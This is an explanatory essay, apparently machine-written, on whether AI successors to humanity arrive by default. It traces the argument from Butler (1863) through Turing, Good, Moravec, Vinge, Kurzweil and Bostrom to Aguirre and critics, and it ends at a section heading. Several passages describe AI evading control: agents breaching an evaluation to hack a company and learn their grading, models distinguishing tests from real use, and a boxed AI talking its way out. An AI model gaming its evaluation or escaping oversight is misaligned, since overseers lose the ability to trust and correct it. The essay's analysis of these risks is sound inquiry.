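# Is humanity building its own successors, and does it happen by default?

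## What the claim says

On one view of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers are building humanity's successors, machines that will think better than people, run faster and in greater numbers, and take over work and decisions that now belong to people. Those who hold this view usually add that nobody has to choose this outcome. Rival companies and governments, each pursuing its own advantage, would arrive at it separately, and people would not automatically control what they had made. Versions of the argument go back to 1863, and by 2026 people in the industry commonly discussed it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who described superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as something "which we cannot stop at this point".

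The argument has four steps:

1. Machines can exceed people. Human intelligence is not an upper limit.
2. Present research leads there. The methods that laboratories already use will, with more computing power and refinement, produce such machines.
3. It takes no common decision. Competitors get there even if most of them would rather go slower.
4. People do not automatically control the result. Control needs work that may not get done in time.

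A person can accept the early steps and reject the later ones. Even someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Whether the outcome would be bad is a separate question. Some people would welcome it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, cites a description of them as thinking that AI is "our rightful heir".

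### Three roles

A successor here is anything that takes over a role people now hold, and it need not be a new species. The roles that matter most are those of most capable thinker, main worker and final decision-maker. Even among people, different individuals can hold these roles. For example, a minister can overrule cleverer officials who do most of the work.

Hurricane forecasting shows how a machine can take over one role, predicting a storm's path, and leave the others to people. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and a model from Google DeepMind is now among its best aids. That model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf coast in October 2026, conventional models at first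 predicted that it would hit southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

People still do much of the work, though. Specialists at the center read live aircraft and satellite data, judge which models fit a given storm, blend them and decide what to tell the public. Their work is useful because an individual model's forecast can swing sharply from one update to the next, and the center's blend predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind's model did. That advantage may not last, because AI forecasting gains in a year what used to take a decade or more, as the hurricane expert Michael Lowry told Meszaros. If a model came to beat the blend on everything, the only argument left for keeping the specialists would be that somebody has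 to be accountable for the warning.

### Models, agents and alignment

Forecasters also told Meszaros that they are uneasy because they do not know why the AI model gets the right answer. This lack of understanding comes from how developers build such systems.

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight or parameter, and large models have billions or trillions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. Then, in pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. The training software compares the prediction with what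 actually came next, turns the difference into an error score L, and works out for every weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the adjustment. Nobody writes in rules about grammar or chemistry. Whatever the network learns about either is stored in the weights, and people cannot simply read it there.

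Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers call this calculation "compute". Running the finished model also takes compute, and with more of it developers can run more copies or have the model work longer on each problem. At the start of 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The next stage is post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and they reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and code, outputs that pass automated checks. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Through it, models have learned to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and much of the recent progress has come from this.

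A model that only answers questions leaves any action to people. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, and runs it in a loop in which the model plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again until the task is done. Most worries about control are about agents, because they can do part of a job or make decisions that no person reviews.

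Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what people intend and value. It differs from capability, since a system could understand what its developers want and still pursue something else. It also differs from control in the engineer's sense, which means barriers that should hold even against an uncooperative system, such as sealed test environments, monitors and an off switch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that alignment research has concentrated on post-training methods: training on human ratings, training the model to follow written principles, and teaching it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The paper also reports that what a model reads about AI during pre-training affects how aligned it becomes, and that post-training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

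All these methods either reward a model's outputs or train it to imitate example outputs. Developers cannot tell from a good score alone whether a model shares their aims or has only learned which answers score well.

### Three meanings of "by default"

Something happens by default if it happens when nobody takes a deliberate, coordinated step to prevent it. A treaty that halted AI research would therefore not refute a claim about what happens by default, because the treaty would be such a step. But writers use "by default" in three different predictions, and evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

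The mildest prediction is that AI surpasses people by default. It would count against this if several well-funded laboratories kept trying, with growing compute, and their systems still stayed below expert level for years in some broad field such as scientific research or management. Present methods would then not be leading to AI that surpasses people. A collapse in funding would also count against the prediction, because research could end without anyone having decided to stop it.

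A stronger prediction is that once machines are better and cheaper, employers, customers and officials will hand them one role after another, so that AI replaces people by default. Evidence against this would be a role that people keep for a long time even though a machine does it better and costs less, and no law reserves it for humans. The hurricane center is only a partial counterexample, because its staff still add accuracy and, as a public agency, it has no competitor to undercut it.

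Another prediction is that AI escapes human control by default, so that systems built with ordinary commercial care end up acting against people's wishes and nobody can correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", so an agent that breaks out of a test and is shut down the next day would not qualify. A system more capable than its overseers that kept accepting correction, despite a real opportunity to resist, would count against the prediction. Good behaviour from weaker systems is poor evidence, because a misaligned system with no chance of resisting successfully might behave just as well. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

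None of these predictions implies the next. A firm could replace its whole staff with machines that do exactly what the owner asks. A system can also escape its restraints without surpassing people in general. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the incident at length.

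Optimists also use "by default", but for the opposite forecast. The post *senses of alignment by default* lays out five positions, from alignment as a certainty to alignment as nearly impossible. In the most hopeful ones, advanced intelligence necessarily, or nearly always, brings aligned behaviour with it. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues from experience instead: models have read plenty about AI takeover, nobody has observed them scheming to bring one about, and they are not clever enough to hide such a scheme in their chain of thought. This is a fair point about the models it describes, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding things.

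### Aguirre's version

*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, is the best current statement of the whole chain. Aguirre writes as a campaigner. AI Frontiers, which published the essay, introduces him as a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which coordinated a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments.

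Aguirre writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he suggests reading as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system that matches or exceeds human experts across a breadth of tasks with no supervision. He thinks such a system would exceed people almost at once, because anyone with the hardware can copy an AI that has learned a skill, the copies can pass new knowledge to each other as changes in their weights, and more compute makes each of them run faster. He infers mostly from companies' spending and intent that present research leads to AGI. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme cost, and several of their executives expect AGI within a decade. This shows that they are trying hard, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

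*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's longer essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), gives the fullest treatment of the claim about common decisions. Aguirre treats the race as a game with four possible endings: the racers stop, by agreement or under outside force; one of them wins and prevents the rest from continuing; they destroy each other's capacity to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same pace. Stopping is hard because each racer fears that the others will carry on, and winning is hard because a nuclear-armed rival that thinks it is about to lose everything has a strong motive to attack first. Unless something halts the race, Aguirre expects either catastrophic conflict or a world in which AI, rather than any human group, has won. This argument depends heavily on what the racers believe. Aguirre acknowledges that governments'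 incentives would change if they came to see the race as suicidal, and cites the arms agreements near the end of the Cold War.

Aguirre describes two ways humans could lose control to AI. In the shorter essay, somebody releases or steals an AGI's weights, and users train away its safeguards, as they did with Meta's Llama 2 for about $200. The freed system gathers resources, copies and improves itself, and becomes a "successor species". In the longer version, companies and armies delegate decisions to AI because their rivals do, until the person nominally in charge is just clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre therefore separates the replacement of humans, which he already sees in jobs and media, from the replacement of humanity as the dominant power on Earth. The Llama 2 case supports only part of the first scenario, because it shows that safeguards can be removed for little money but doesn't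 show whether a model without them would seek power.

Aguirre's case that nobody could control a superintelligence rests partly on an analogy, a fern trying to run General Motors, and partly on cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Aguirre paraphrases the law as requiring a controller to have as many knobs as the system has degrees of freedom. The law's simplest form is weaker. If disturbances come in D kinds, each needing a different response, and the regulator has R responses, it cannot narrow the outcomes to fewer than D/R kinds. The number of knobs people need therefore depends on how finely they want to steer, and a shareholder steers General Motors with very few. The fern's real problem is that nobody at the company has to care about it. Aguirre comes close to saying this in a footnote, where the company does what the fern wants only so far as its leaders happen to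 care about ferns. The argument about control therefore depends on alignment, meaning whether a superintelligence would care about what people want.

Aguirre's claim is strictly about what happens by default, and he does not regard the outcome as inevitable. He writes that people could in principle build AGI and stay in charge through a cooperative and deliberate international effort quite unlike the present one.

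### Who disputes what

The least contested step is that machines can exceed people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expects this to happen in our lifetime. The main dissent is about how to picture AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor group it with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. Defining successors by role meets part of that objection, because we can ask whether a person or an AI makes a decision without assuming that the AI is a creature.

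Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that current research is leading to successors. According to Park Ji-eun's report for iNews24 (2026), LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that today's AI, outside mathematics and software, reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that machines need a new kind of system to understand the physical world. Mathematics and software are a large exception, since they make up much of AI research.

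*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks the idea that no common decision is needed, treating inevitability as a story that technology "prophets" promote. Some powerful people believe this story. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

The claim about control draws the most opposition. LeCun calls the agent break-outs of 2026 "totally preventable" and blames badly designed test environments, though Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, are deeply concerned. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that models pick up human norms by learning from human language. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan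 Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, expects safeguards to improve step by step with the models, while the longtime AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears there is too little time for that. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, but remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investment and policy. Control that depends on such investment does not come by default, so on this point they are closer to Aguirre than their dislike of his picture suggests. They disagree with him about how much effort it would take and whether ordinary companies and regulators could supply it.

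## 1863 to 2005: early arguments and first forecasts

Samuel Butler made much of Aguirre's argument in 1863, in a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler was an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, who later became a novelist, and he signed the letter with the pen name Cellarius. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and the letter, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied his theory to machinery, partly as a joke.

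### Butler and the breeding of machines

Butler argued that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, but far faster. Usefulness replaces natural selection, because people build more of the machines that serve them well and stop building the others. The watch, for example, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. People therefore act as breeders, selecting partly for "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

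Humanity could build its successors without anyone intending to. A mill owner who buys a better engine only wants cheaper cotton. Butler wrote little about rivalry between owners, which later writers made central to the argument, but he did describe a growing dependence on machines, with more people every day spending their working lives tending or improving them. He expected people to end up in roughly the position of horses and dogs today, and thought they might live quite comfortably, since the machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. He also saw that this protection might end, because it lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and people have an interest in bringing that about.

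Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, without exception. If readers objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". That doesn't follow, because people couldn't give up farming either, and wheat doesn't govern them. Dependence makes it hard to turn back, but a machine holds the role of decision-maker only if it makes decisions, which a steam engine doesn't do.

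### Turing and Wiener on control

By 1951 there were machines that could follow a program, and Alan Turing, who had laid the mathematical foundations of computing, thought that some machines would eventually think. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", and referred listeners to *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler had reused his letter. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, lists the talk under the possibility that machine takeover could quickly follow machine intelligence.

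Turing went directly from cleverer machines to machines in control. That step needs a reason, because clever subordinates often do as they are told. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered one that does not require the machine to be cleverer than people. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

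His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it stopped playing, searched the record of past games for the weights that best fitted its wins, and resumed with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

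Wiener illustrated his point about speed with a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. To correct a machine, people need a way to change its course, and they must notice the problem, understand it and act before the machine does something irreversible. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the machine has gone wrong. Wiener compared this failure to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal of their position, so the patient falls over.

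The danger grows when the machine has a badly chosen goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a military machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. He wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be certain beforehand that its goal is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Alignment researchers still work on this problem.

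The bottle factory example also shows how much ordinary precautions could do, such as having the owner count the stock every week. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to think. But such pauses slow the machine down, and an owner whose competitors run theirs without pauses has a reason to drop them. Wiener's argument therefore shows that people have to give up some speed to keep control, and whether they lose control depends on whether they are willing to slow down.

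He also argued from slavery. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. This argument is weaker, because a Greek slave already had his own wishes before he was enslaved. Whether a machine has wishes that conflict with its owner's depends on how people build and train it.

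### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument that machines would soon leave people far behind. Muehlhauser traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, but the famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Written out as steps, his argument runs:

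1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

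Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine designs better than people do, not that it can design something better than itself, and still less that its successors can keep doing so at a useful pace. For that, Good needs a premise he never states, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to reach. Otherwise, the improvements can continue forever but add little in total. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and the gains in later generations are 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The premise may well be true, but it is a claim about how hard AI research is, and nobody can settle it from a definition.

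Good came closest to defending it in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, meaning far beyond human level. He gave no evidence for the factor of two.

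Good assumed more than his argument needed. A machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could start an intelligence explosion, even if it was worse than people at writing novels or running a company. The explosion could therefore begin while people still held most of their roles.

Good also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This answers the worry about the job, but a more serious problem is that a machine with aims of its own would want its successor to share them, so it too would have to solve the alignment problem before building one.

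Whether people could control the machine depends mostly on the proviso about docility in step 6, and Good spent little time on it. The proviso is also oddly circular, because people would be relying on the machine to tell them how to control it. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses, but he added that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. Still, his paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

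Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and he was wrong. His prediction of the method was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through reward and punishment, and would pick up the meanings of words without its designers first solving the theoretical problems of meaning. He got details wrong, such as his suggestion to connect the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, but developers make language models in a broadly similar way, although these learn mostly by predicting text.

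### Moravec's measure of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate when computers would be powerful enough. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand what it does and robot builders had written programs to do the same thing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. So matching the retina takes

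1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 million. To get from the retina to the brain, Moravec scaled up by size. In a version of the calculation that the Foresight Institute quotes, he compared the 0.02 grams of processing tissue in the retina with a brain of 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times heavier:

10⁹ × 75,000 = 7.5 × 10¹³,

which he rounded up to 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion instructions per second. (The 1998 paper compares volumes, uses a factor of 100,000 and arrives at the same round number.)

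The estimate assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that a program can reproduce what a group of neurons does without simulating each one. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. Simulating every neuron separately might take a thousand times as much computing power. He offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because Moravec had no independent measure of how much of Kasparov's brain was playing chess.

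Moravec's calculation did well as a forecast of hardware, though. He predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. AI programs in 1998 ran on machines that managed about 500 million, which left between 17 and 18 doublings to go. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, or until 2024 at one every 18 months. A graphics card that Nvidia released for gamers in 2022, at about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's B200, a chip that companies use to train and run AI models, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ at the lower precision such models need, or about 20 times Moravec's figure for a brain. The comparison is rough, since an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of his instructions. It also favors the chip because it leaves out memory. Moravec estimated that a brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes, and a B200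 has around a five-hundredth of that.

In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach that speed first, but he thought little would come of it because nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Even with free use of the machine, researchers would not have known what to run on it. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind once somebody has the right program, and finding that program is a separate task.

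It is also a much bigger task. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on Moravec's figures the brain of a thirty-year-old has performed about 10²³ operations while learning. Outside estimates put the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 200 times as much. Part of the reason is that evolution has already shaped the brain before it starts learning. Moravec foresaw some of this. He expected big computers at the factory to do the learning and copy the results into cheap robots, so that each new robot would be "born" fully educated.

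Some people who took machine intelligence seriously doubted that hardware was the problem. The Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about the consequences of an intelligence explosion, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and would need new insight. The Foresight Institute asked what would happen if the missing method were found only after the hardware to run a human-level mind was already cheap. Moravec's best reply was that from 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while AI researchers, short of money, kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. He thought this was largely why the field had not advanced in those thirty years. Later events support him to a considerable degree. Researchers did need new ideas, but once they had enough compute to train large networks as well as run them, training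 produced much of the missing software.

Moravec compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands already under water, chess and theorem proving were foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were peaks, which he expected to be submerged within half a century. Progress has been uneven. Chatbots became good at conversation while robots still had trouble folding laundry, so machines have taken longer to match people who do skilled manual work than many who work with words.

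### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's intelligence explosion with Moravec's hardware trends at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working. AI was one of his four routes to it, along with large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

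Vinge's main addition was a claim about competition: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He said that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome. Vinge was claiming that the Singularity needed no common decision, thirty years before companies were racing to build AGI. He asserted this more than he argued it. A ban that only one country observes does fail in the way he describes, but he did not discuss a ban that many countries enforce on each other.

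Vinge was more careful about control. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machinery atom by atom, had suggested keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers and using only their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. In one of the masters' days, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would also get the door opened. This extends Wiener's point about speed from a machine that makes mistakes too fast to one that plans against its keepers, and it assumes that the machine wants to get out. Vinge also doubted that rules built into the machine would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and buyers would prefer the rival.

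Unlike most forecasters, Vinge described what we would see if his prediction failed. If brains were far more powerful than Moravec thought, or if engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of chip design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and superhuman machine intelligence would never arrive. Something similar happened to processor clock speeds, which stalled around 2005 because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers kept increasing computing power by putting more processing units side by side, a design that suits neural networks well.

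The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known dates, and he had a more general reason than Vinge for trusting the trend. According to *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article, he traced the exponential growth of computing back past the microchip to transistors, vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical calculators. Since the growth had continued through four changes of technology, he expected it to continue after the microchip too. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, meaning the year people create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

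These forecasts can now be checked against what happened, as can one that Wiener reported. His friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and an annotated edition of his paper puts the actual wait at about 23 years.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | When | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's friends | Computers play master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | Right |
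| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | Before 2000, more likely than not | Wrong |
| Moravec | Brain-level computing power in home computers | Before 2030 | About right for speed, far short for memory |
| Vinge | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023, and not before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed the thirty-year date, still inside the wider range |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due |
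| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was nowhere near superhuman in general. By December 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but no system was better than the best people at nearly everything. Many researchers once thought Vinge's outer limit of 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029 were absurdly early, but those dates no longer look eccentric. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure a billionfold increase in intelligence.

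The forecasters did best where they could extend a measured curve, such as computing power for a given price. Their success there is not evidence for the whole argument, because none of them had a curve for control or for how willingly people would hand over decisions. On those questions, the passing of the forecast dates is not evidence either way.

### Children or replacements

Most of these writers assumed that people would regret being surpassed by machines, but Moravec did not. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture and carry it further than biology could. Parents expect their children to outlive and perhaps outdo them, and Moravec thought people could feel the same way about machines.

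Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), an essay for *Scientific American*. He began with the limits of the human body and brain. The longest human lifespan had stayed near 115 years despite centuries of better medicine. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist, had reviewed many memory experiments and found that people retain no more than about 2 bits of information per second. At that rate, someone who studied for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, which is less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to add artificial parts to their brains and eventually replace every part, turning themselves into machines. These new minds could think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year.

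Minsky therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children".

His argument is strongest for a person who replaces worn-out parts of the brain one at a time and remains, or at least feels, the same person throughout. It applies much less to a company that trains a separate machine from scratch and sells its services, as AI companies now do, because the people such a machine replaces do not become the machine. Moravec's comparison with children fits this case better, especially since language models learn from what people have written. But children also inherit their parents' bodies, needs and feelings, which are a large part of why each generation cares about things the last one would recognise. Nobody in the 1990s had shown that machines would inherit anything similar.

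Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed much the same forecasts and was appalled by them. He had met Kurzweil in 1998 and read an early copy of one of his books. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, Joy accepted that computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence might arrive by about 2030. The idea of robots as humanity's descendants did not comfort him, because he thought they would be a separate species and that people who copied their minds into machines would probably not survive the process in any sense that mattered to him.

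Joy also worried that small groups could do the damage. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, but he argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manufacture of materials and machines atom by atom) would mostly take knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. One mistake or one malicious person might then be enough to cause a disaster. He proposed that scientists and governments give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment".

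Vinge had already dismissed this as impossible, arguing that somebody else would carry on. Joy answered that the United States had given up biological weapons on its own, before any treaty required it, and that international agreements against biological and chemical weapons followed. He conceded that the new technologies would be harder to monitor. Military laboratories had made most of the weapons covered by those agreements, but private companies seeking profit were developing the technologies Joy feared, and inspectors would need access to their trade secrets.

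## 2000 to 2014: why machine minds could be faster, more numerous and hard to control

Joy's warning rested on forecasts of computing power. Over the next fourteen years, a few philosophers and computer scientists argued in more detail that machine minds could outdo human ones and that people would struggle to control them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His claims about speed and numbers rest on physics and arithmetic, and can now be compared with measurements of current models. His case about control is an argument about goals, which is harder to test.

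### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines it, does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system "across many very general domains", in the EA Forum's wording. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. People differ from other animals in roughly this way. Vinge had asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and presumably it would not.

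Which form matters depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a 2014 reading group on the book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Computer engineers have a formula for this limit, called Amdahl's law. If workers can share out a fraction p of a job and must do the rest one step after another, then N workers finish it

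1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one worker. When p is 0.9, 950 workers are only 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers gets past ten. Bostrom thought, however, that any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two, so a machine that was ahead of people in only one way might not stay like that for long.

### What hardware and copying allow

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at about 120 metres a second, according to Shortform's summary of the book. Electronic components switch billions of times a second, and signals between them can travel at close to the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5* estimates that a machine's components are about ten million times faster than a brain's and communicate about two million times faster. Signal speed also limits how large a brain or computer can be, and a brain is further confined by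 the skull. A nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and light travels 375 kilometres in that time. A company could therefore keep adding chips until a computer filled several large buildings, and its parts would still exchange signals sooner than opposite ends of a brain do.

Copying may matter more than either. Moravec had expected factories to copy one machine's learning into many robots. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes 80 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second.

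Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose N copies work on different problems, and for each copy the training software calculates the slope g = ∂L/∂w, as in ordinary training. The software can average these slopes and update every copy at once:

w ← w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Every copy then learns something from what all the others encountered. People have no equivalent, and pass on knowledge slowly through speech, writing and practice. If developers keep a model's weights fixed between releases, its copies can share only notes until the next round of training.

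*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI copies could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. The compute available for running models was increasing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, which together give the 25-fold figure. Neither trend is certain to last, but even a few years at that rate would enormously increase the number of copies.

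Current models are faster than people, but by much less than the speed of their components would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that the model produces about 110 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so Neon writes about 5,000 words a minute. People speak at about 150, which makes the model about 33 times as fast, a useful lead but far short of ten million times. To produce each token, the chips have to fetch billions of weights from memory and process them, whereas the connections in a brain all operate at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed a faster model, Mercury 2, in July 2026. It produced 939 tokens per second, about 280 times the speed of speech, but was not among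 the most capable models. Words per minute are also a poor measure of thought, since models write out a good deal of reasoning that a person would do without words or skip.

### Ten working years in 21 hours

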